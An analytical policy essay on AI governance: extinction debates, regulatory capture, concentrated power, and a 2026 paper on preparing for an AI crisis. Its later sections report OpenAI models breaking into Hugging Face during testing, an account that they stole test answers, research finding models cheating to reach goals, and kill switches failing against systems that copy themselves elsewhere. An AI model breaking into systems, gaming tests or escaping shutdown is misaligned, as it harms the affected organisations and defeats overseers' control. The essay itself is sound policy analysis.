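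Krasodomski had opened the event by citing both a new book by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that everyone will die if anyone builds superhuman AI, and the psychologist Gary Marcus, who doubts that language models will lead to superintelligence. Goldfarb-Tarrant thought that the loudest voices on both sides oversimplified and that the risk depended on how people used a system. An airline cannot accept an assistant that often books the wrong flight, but a fraudster can accept many failed attempts, so harmful uses may spread faster than helpful ones. Biggs said that people were already using AI to find victims for scams on a large scale. He expected it to take over more and more tasks "until there is nothing left". Goldfarb-Tarrant disagreed, though neither of them predicted extinction.

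### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when companies shape, to their own advantage, the rules meant to restrain them. At the October 2023 panel, Meg Davis, a professor at the University of Warwick, asked about companies that framed the debate and influenced laws to protect their interests. She mentioned that the summit had been criticised for using the term "frontier AI", which she traced to OpenAI. In her view, OpenAI had been two-faced about regulation.

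If a government requires a licence for powerful models, with expensive tests and audits, a company with billions of dollars can pay for them, but a start-up or a university may not be able to. The licence then protects the companies that are already ahead. If officials also concentrate on future models, they may give less attention to the products those companies sell today.

Kleinman replied that companies always lobby to shape rules that affect them. Rules can even suit companies, she said, because those that comply can disclaim responsibility when something goes wrong. She still wanted the companies involved because they knew what they were building. O'Donovan had made the same point about expertise when O'Sullivan asked her about regulatory capture. That expertise is a reason for governments to consult companies, but governments would still need a way to avoid depending on them. Bengio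 agreed with Kleinman and proposed greater legal liability for harm, which would frighten companies into spending more on safety.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, went further a few days later. In posts quoted in ITPro's *Can the UK's AI Safety Summit succeed?*, he accused people in the industry of attempting regulatory capture. He said that Bengio, Hinton and Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, were "giving ammunition to those who are lobbying for a ban" on open AI research. He warned that this would leave a small number of companies in control of AI. Meta had its own interest in the argument, because it had released its Llama models for others to build on.

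A similar argument appeared at Chatham House the following June, when Krasodomski, Gwagwa and colleagues (2024) published nine essays as *Artificial intelligence and the challenge for global governance*. In the essay on open-source AI, Alek Tarkowski said that big companies equated closed models with responsibility and open ones with risk. He argued that licensing could concentrate development among major players, and that fears of AI, most of them "uncertain, extrapolated and exaggerated", were helping to cement those companies' power. He wanted lighter rules for open-source developers and more public investment.

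The charge is plausible, but a company can profit from a warning that is also true, and many of the people who warn of extinction do not work for AI companies. Swoboda and colleagues also point out that industries such as tobacco and energy have usually played down the dangers of their products, and that a company that talks up catastrophe may attract more regulation. The charge can be tested against what companies ask for and what they get. According to figures that Wilkinson and colleagues collected, the digital industry's reported spending on lobbying in Brussels grew by more than 50 per cent in the four years to 2025, to $175 million. The total does not show what the lobbyists wanted, but Wilkinson and colleagues also describe a general retreat from strict rules, in which industry pressure helped to shift the European Union's focus from safety towards competitiveness. Companies have therefore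 had at least as much success in weakening rules as in turning them against smaller rivals.

Goldfarb-Tarrant, who works for one of these companies, told Chatham House that she still wanted regulation because companies put their resources where the market pushes them, especially during a race, and the market does not always reward what is good for society. Customers' contracts had sometimes required her to add safety measures, usually because of older laws on matters such as discrimination. She criticised the European Union's AI Act for measuring risk by the amount of computation used in training, because such technical details soon go out of date. The organisers of the pause letter had favoured the same measure.

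### Concentrated control as a danger to democracy

Bengio also gave the 2023 panel an argument that connects fear of frontier AI with distrust of large companies. AI systems will become more capable, he said, and people, companies and countries can use any powerful tool to gain more power. The more powerful the tool, the greater the risk that one of them will end up dominating the economy, politics or military affairs. Democracy means sharing power, so AI threatens it unless democracies create protections in advance. The threat exists even if AI stays under human control, and an AI that obeys its owner perfectly could make it worse.

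Bengio applied the same reasoning to countries. If the United States alone controlled the most powerful AI, one election could bring to power a populist government that used it for its own political or military benefit. He called this a "single point of failure" and preferred an agreement among many countries on principles such as human rights and peaceful use.

Tarkowski shares this fear but draws nearly the opposite conclusion about policy. Bengio's licences would leave a few companies with the most powerful models and rely on governments to supervise them. Tarkowski's open models would let many more people study and adapt the technology, and he pointed to BLOOM, a language model that more than 1,000 researchers built together. But published models are hard to contain, as Afina and Lewis warned. Licensing therefore makes misuse easier to prevent but increases the danger of concentrated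 power, and open release does the reverse. The choice depends partly on how dangerous the models are. Open release poses little danger for a system that translates Māori but could be very dangerous for one that helps people design weapons.

The other essays in the collection by Krasodomski and colleagues dealt more with power than with extinction. Krasodomski wrote in the introduction that headline-grabbing warnings of existential risk had "somewhat faded", and worried that democracies had gone back to being regulators and were leaving state-backed AI to authoritarian governments. Bronwen Maddox, the institute's director, recalled in the foreword that Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had interviewed Elon Musk at the time of the Bletchley summit, when one might have expected the elected leader to be answering the questions. But she also thought that people could exaggerate the power of technology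 companies, since governments still shut down internet access and control exports of chips. Arthur Gwagwa saw the concentration of power as a colonial problem too, because African countries had to choose between American and Chinese technology, and even Europe's protective rules could impose foreign values on them.

### Company money and public capacity

Wilkinson and colleagues' paper of March 2026, which is mainly about preparing for a crisis, shows how far corporate spending exceeds public funding for AI regulation and safety. It puts the largest cloud companies' expected capital spending at $527 billion in 2026. The European Union set aside €1 billion to implement and enforce its AI Act. The British government gave its AI Safety Institute £100 million over two years, which the paper describes as less than major laboratories spend in a week. The paper's projection of $100 billion for a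 single future training run deserves less weight because it rests on a magazine article from April 2023.

The companies are spending mostly on data centres, and a regulator does not need to spend as much as the industry it regulates. But it does need enough computing power to test models, salaries that attract experts, and the legal right to see how companies train and test their systems. Wilkinson and colleagues report that regulators largely lack all three and rely on what companies choose to tell them. This supports Bennett's view of regulators' capacity more than O'Donovan's, at least for the most advanced models.

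Two of the 2024 essays discussed public alternatives. Elliot Jones considered a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory, in which governments would pool money for safety research. It might draw scientists from private companies, but those companies could come to dominate it because it would still need their models and data. Jones thought CERN's system of one vote per member state offered some protection. He also warned that a purely technical approach could distract from regulation and public debate, which is a form of the distraction argument that does not mention extinction.

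Brandon Jackson proposed a publicly owned British AI Corporation, modelled on the BBC. He argued that the government had concentrated on making frontier systems safer and ignored what worried the public most, the effect of AI on jobs and society. He cited a 2023 poll in which only 18 per cent of British people trusted technology companies to develop AI responsibly, and 14 per cent trusted the government to regulate it responsibly. The corporation would start with about £250 million, enough to pay 500 people an average of £100,000 a year for five years, and would later be funded mainly by its users. The largest cloud companies, at the rate forecast for 2026, spend £250 million in under six hours. The corporation could offer the public a more accountable service, but it would have little influence over how private laboratories build their most powerful models.

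## Planning for an AI crisis and the 2026 debate on slowing down

Wilkinson and colleagues do not expect governments to restrain the most powerful AI companies in normal times. In their March 2026 paper, they argue that an AI crisis could briefly make a binding international agreement possible, and that governments, companies and international bodies should prepare for that moment now. They call this approach "second-best". They would prefer an agreement before any disaster, but think present politics rules one out.

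### Why they expect deadlock

The United States and China are far ahead of other countries in AI, and Wilkinson and colleagues think neither will accept enforceable limits. Washington can regulate American companies through its own laws, so it gains little from a treaty. Beijing will not let outsiders see the confidential weights of Chinese models or how developers train them. Each also hopes to be first to build AI that would give it an advantage no rival could match. Wilkinson and colleagues call losing this race an "existential risk", but by this they seem to mean a threat to a country's position, not to the human species.

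Other governments have little power to break the deadlock, and many do not want to. Britain and other middle powers want investment and access to the best models. Most developing countries depend on American or Chinese technology. The United Nations cannot force its members to comply, and because it works by consensus, it tends to produce the weakest text that everyone will accept. Governments also disagree about the danger, so they cannot agree on a limit. Few of them can check what companies report about their models, so they could not tell whether somebody had broken one.

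The paper accepts that countries can still cooperate on narrow issues. Its argument is about binding rules for the most advanced models, and China's objection to inspection is the hardest part to answer. A crisis might make Beijing more willing to negotiate, but the weights of Chinese models would be just as secret as before.

### How a crisis could change what governments accept

In ordinary times, a ministry, company or ally that dislikes a new rule can often delay or block it, and few people notice the cost of doing nothing. A "focusing event", a rare and highly visible shock, makes that cost obvious. Leaders then have days to decide, and opponents find it harder to say no. The chance to act passes when public attention moves on or the opponents regroup. Wilkinson and colleagues cite the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear disaster, after which governments agreed on safety conventions that Cold War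 tensions had blocked.

They imagine several kinds of AI crisis. Failures could spread from one AI system to another and freeze financial markets, or autonomous weapons could misidentify their targets and start a conflict. A fault at the main AI providers could stop banks, hospitals and food distribution at once. People could also lose control of an AI system.

The paper argues that four factors decide whether a crisis leads to lasting rules. Suppose a faulty AI system cut off the electricity in several countries. The first factor is *framing*, or whether officials present the failure as one supplier's mistake or as a danger to every grid. The second is *legitimate authority*, since someone the grid operators trust would have to be able to order them to disconnect the system. The third is *existing channels* for that order and any later rules, such as emergency laws or an international forum,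 because governments rarely manage to build these during a crisis. The fourth is *aligned incentives*, because governments and companies would need continuing reasons to keep the new rules after the power came back. The paper's conclusion adds a fifth condition, technical tools for governing AI.

### Lessons from banks, ransomware and a pandemic

Wilkinson and colleagues compare three earlier crises. Their main example of success is the response to the financial crisis of 2007–08, which wiped out more than $2 trillion in asset value. Central banks and finance ministries provided guarantees, bailouts and emergency loans. The G20 became the leading forum for economic cooperation, governments created the Financial Stability Board to watch for risks to the whole financial system, and the Basel III rules required banks to hold more capital. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that the response was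 fast because the crisis hit all the major economies together, experts understood how losses passed from bank to bank, and most of the institutions that led the response already existed. But poorer countries had little say in the new rules, even though the crisis had hurt them too.

The second case is WannaCry, a ransomware attack that infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day in May 2017. It locked files at over 34 per cent of trusts in Britain's National Health Service and cost the service £92 million. One estimate put the worldwide cost at around $8 billion. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. An independent researcher stopped the spread on the first evening by buying a web domain. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was new, but its technical expertise allowed it to coordinate the response. The government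 later centralised its handling of such attacks.

WannaCry changed much less internationally, because no institution had the authority to act or a plan ready. The paper credits the attack with helping states clarify that hospitals and other vital services are off limits. WannaCry may have strengthened the relevant norms, but as the paper also notes, a UN group had already developed them in 2015, two years before the attack.

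COVID-19 is a warning about how governments might handle an AI crisis. They recorded more than 7 million deaths, and estimates of the true toll range from 19.2 million to 36.3 million. The World Health Organization declared an emergency in January 2020 but could not make governments follow a common plan. Governments argued about where the virus came from, competed for vaccines and blamed each other, while many citizens distrusted the experts. In the later Pandemic Agreement, important commitments, such as fair access to vaccines, are missing or non-binding.

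These cases are better evidence for building institutions early than for predicting which crises will lead to agreement. The authors conclude from the financial crisis that economic shocks to all major powers offer the best prospects for comprehensive rules, and from WannaCry that responses to narrow, technical crises may be easier to coordinate. But COVID-19 affected every major power and still produced little agreement, so shared harm is not enough. Three crises, chosen partly because the responses differed so much, cannot show how much each factor matters.

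A loss of control over AI could easily resemble COVID-19 more than the financial crisis. Experts might disagree about whether a model had acted on its own or someone had directed it, and governments could blame the company or country that built it. According to the paper itself, such disputes ruined the response to the pandemic.

### What they want ready in advance

The most ambitious recommendation is to draft treaties before anyone is ready to sign them. Wilkinson and colleagues cite an American-led draft on hydrofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerant gases, that existed years before governments adopted the Kigali Amendment in 2016. An AI treaty would be divided into modules so that negotiators could pick the parts that fitted the crisis. It would also set "red lines" to mark unacceptable risks. Crossing one, for example by using AI to design a biological weapon, would trigger an agreed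 response such as a duty to report the threat.

This plan runs into the deadlock it is meant to avoid. Under the plan, states must settle the main obligations, and in general terms how to enforce them, when they write the first draft, yet they can leave the hard questions of enforcement and sovereignty until later. If the United States and China will not discuss inspection now, the draft will probably leave it out, although it would take longest to negotiate in an emergency. The draft could still save time on definitions, contact points and reporting duties.

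Other measures need no agreement between Washington and Beijing. Governments could give AI safety and security institutes formal duties in a crisis, and the funding to carry them out. They could pass laws that let officials demand data or temporarily restrict a system when certain conditions are met, subject to court oversight. Allied countries could form joint teams of technical experts, as health agencies do during outbreaks, and practise with simulated emergencies. The paper also proposes private lines of communication between rivals, like the Cold War hotline between Moscow and Washington. It calls for international bodies to help poorer countries prepare, so that the next set of rules is less one-sided than the one that followed the financial crisis.

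Developers would have to build some of the tools themselves. The paper recommends circuit breakers, which interrupt a model when it starts to produce something dangerous, and "kill switches", which shut down or pause a system. It asks companies to adopt these controls voluntarily, on the view that binding global rules are decades away at best. A kill switch is useful only if somebody notices the problem in time and the system has not copied itself to, or broken into, computers the switch does not reach.

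### Crises that leave no aftermath

Wilkinson and colleagues note that people who want rules for AI have very different aims. Some hope to prevent human extinction, others to limit economic or political disruption, and others to protect national industries or even speed up AI. They decline to "arbitrate among them" or to say what good rules would contain. People who disagree about extinction can therefore use the same plan, but the plan could also succeed by the paper's terms if it produced a durable agreement that did little about the worst risks.

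A more basic limit of the plan is that it needs governments to survive the crisis, learn from it and negotiate afterwards. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Existential Risks* (2002) that trial and error cannot work for existential risks, because nobody gets a second attempt after a failure. Societies made cars and aircraft safer by studying crashes, but no one could study an extinction, and a permanent loss of control could leave people alive but unable to act on what they had learned.

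The March paper is therefore a plan for catastrophic risks, not existential ones. It could still reduce existential risk indirectly if a smaller crisis came first, resembled the larger danger and led to rules that would prevent that danger. None of these conditions is certain. After a fraud or a bank failure caused by AI, governments might write strict rules for banks but none for training powerful models.

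Some of the preparations would also be useful before a crisis. An institute that can test models might find a dangerous one before its release, and a working shutdown system could stop an accident from getting worse. These are good reasons for people who fear extinction to support the measures, but such people have little reason to wait for a crisis before asking for limits.

### Applying the four factors to the Hugging Face break-in

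OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, less than four months after the paper appeared. Applying the paper's four factors to the incident is hindsight analysis, not a finding by Wilkinson and colleagues. The incident was also much smaller than the crises they studied, so it can show how ready governments were but cannot prove or refute the paper's thesis.

*Framing* was uncertain from the start. *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026), an unsigned Chatham House expert comment of 24 July, reported that a few cynics had accused OpenAI of "crying wolf" to make its technology look powerful. The comment treated the incident as serious, an apparent example of the old warning that a machine may pursue its task in dangerous ways, but noted that the two companies had given few details. That week, politicians and investors were more interested in Kimi K3, a Chinese model that could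 compete with the best American ones. The comment also said that the OpenAI models had stolen the answers to their test, but METR later found a different main motive. This important error in a sympathetic early account supports the paper's call for joint investigations.

No public body had clear authority over what happened inside OpenAI's laboratory. METR could investigate but not give orders. The American government had power but used it erratically. On 30 June it lifted export restrictions on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, less than three weeks after imposing them. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026), another expert comment, called this approach "volatile" and said it undercut global safety. Britain's AI Security Institute had the technical reputation that the March paper values highly, but no power to inspect an American company's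 private experiments. In the week of the incident, it published research in which every model it tested sometimes cheated to reach a goal.

The existing channels did not fit the incident either. The United States had recently introduced approval windows for new models, but the July comment published by Chatham House pointed out that these were voluntary and that the break-in happened before the audit window. A check before release comes too late if a model can do damage during testing. The comment made a similar objection to proposals to ban Chinese models in America, since the model that escaped was American and ran on American chips in an American data centre.

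Governments and companies had conflicting incentives. The direct victim was one company, so China and the United States did not suffer together as they had in the 2008 financial crisis. President Xi Jinping had called on 17 July for AI to remain under human control, which gave him some common ground with Western governments. But he also promoted a new Chinese-led organisation for AI cooperation, which many saw as a rival to American efforts. American companies all wanted to avoid another such embarrassment, but each still had competitors to beat.

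On 29 September, companies signed a voluntary agreement with President Donald Trump, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The law firm Arnold & Porter discussed it in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for their internal controls were due by 31 January 2027.

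The incident was weak on all four factors, so a modest national agreement is roughly what one would expect. But other explanations fit equally well, including the Trump administration's general dislike of binding rules. The break-in came before the accord but did not necessarily cause it, particularly since several public warnings came in between. The accord is also not the sort of durable international regime that the March paper describes. The auditors could help close the gap that the break-in exposed, but only if the standards cover models still being tested inside a laboratory and the auditors can see what happens there.

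### Calls to slow down

Unlike the signatories of the pause letter, Wilkinson and colleagues did not ask laboratories to stop training larger models. They mention slowdowns and moratoriums only briefly, observing that opponents often reject them for fear of losing the race for superintelligence. They do not say whether a slowdown would be wise.

By September some people inside the AI companies were demanding a slowdown. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on 8 September and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Franzen was more afraid of people using AI to oppress and kill others. Hubinger's figure is a personal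 estimate, but other researchers had given high estimates before. Fortune (2026) cited a 2022 survey in which the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5 per cent chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome. It also reported that the attack on Hugging Face and other unauthorised actions by models had "spooked" many researchers in the laboratories.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published his own warning on 12 September. He said that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months unless companies spent more time on safeguards (Veiga, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, 2026). He wanted them to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" and set out a three-step plan for doing so (AsiaOne, *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*, 2026). More than 1,000 AI workers had petitioned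 the American government, and Sam Altman supported a voluntary slowdown (The Straits Times, *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development*, 2026).

Krasodomski almost certainly meant his September comment as a warning about the two dangers he named, entrenched American laboratories and a sharper rivalry with Beijing. Both dangers are real. If the leading companies wrote the terms of a slowdown, they could lock in their lead. Washington could also make its restraint conditional on tighter limits on Chinese technology, which would give Beijing a reason to see the slowdown as aimed at China. Avoiding both dangers would require outside checks on the leading companies and terms that China could accept.

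Anthropic has recognised the second problem. In a report quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, it concluded that a meaningful slowdown or pause would need several well-funded laboratories near the frontier, in more than one country, to agree. The Council described this as an extremely complex form of arms control. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, has posted a statement on his website whose signatories say that society may need "the option to buy time", but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone and that the tools for a joint slowdown do not exist. The companies' diagnosis is thus close to the March paper's, although they have an obvious interest in saying that nobody can act alone.

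Chatham House published several pieces on the subject that month. *Artificial Intelligence, Real Fears* (Maddox, 2026), an episode of the institute's podcast, discussed whether it was time to slow down. In the autumn issue of *The World Today*, the journalist Sebastian Mallaby, who had written a book about Google DeepMind, called the present "a moment of peril" and said that the sooner governments regulated AI, the better. *We are at a moment of peril with AI* (Chatham House, 2026) also presents his views on how to talk to China about safety and why Europe will have to follow America's lead. Regulating AI is different from slowing it down, since a government can require tests and audits without asking anyone to train models more slowly. The magazine also surveyed six experts, and the questions Chatham House listed when introducing the survey did not specifically mention extinction.

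### Britain's G20 presidency

Chatham House's October expert comment, *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026), says that other middle powers increasingly see the need to cooperate and that Britain should help. According to the March paper, such countries matter even though they do not lead the race, partly because they can host talks, cast deciding votes in international bodies and control important parts of the supply chain.

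On 30 November the prime minister, Burnham, warned that people might find AI harder to control and said that self-improving AI had "come a lot closer in recent months", according to CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that his government planned to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek common safeguards, and to put this ahead of a dedicated AI law at home. Members of parliament were pressing for stronger domestic oversight.

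Krasodomski's December call for guardrails through the G20 is in tension with the March paper he co-wrote. In March he and his co-authors listed the G20 among the bodies that had made no substantial progress on AI and said that better summits would not end the deadlock. But they also described how the G20 became central to the response to the financial crisis. The two positions are compatible if Britain uses its 2027 G20 presidency to get governments to agree on definitions, contacts and draft rules they could use later, but not if it expects the United States and China to accept binding limits that year without a crisis.

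The government's order of priorities is harder to reconcile with the March paper. Britain does not need American or Chinese consent to give its AI Security Institute formal emergency duties or to let ministers restrict a dangerous system. If it waits for an international agreement first, a crisis could arrive before it has either the agreement or the powers.
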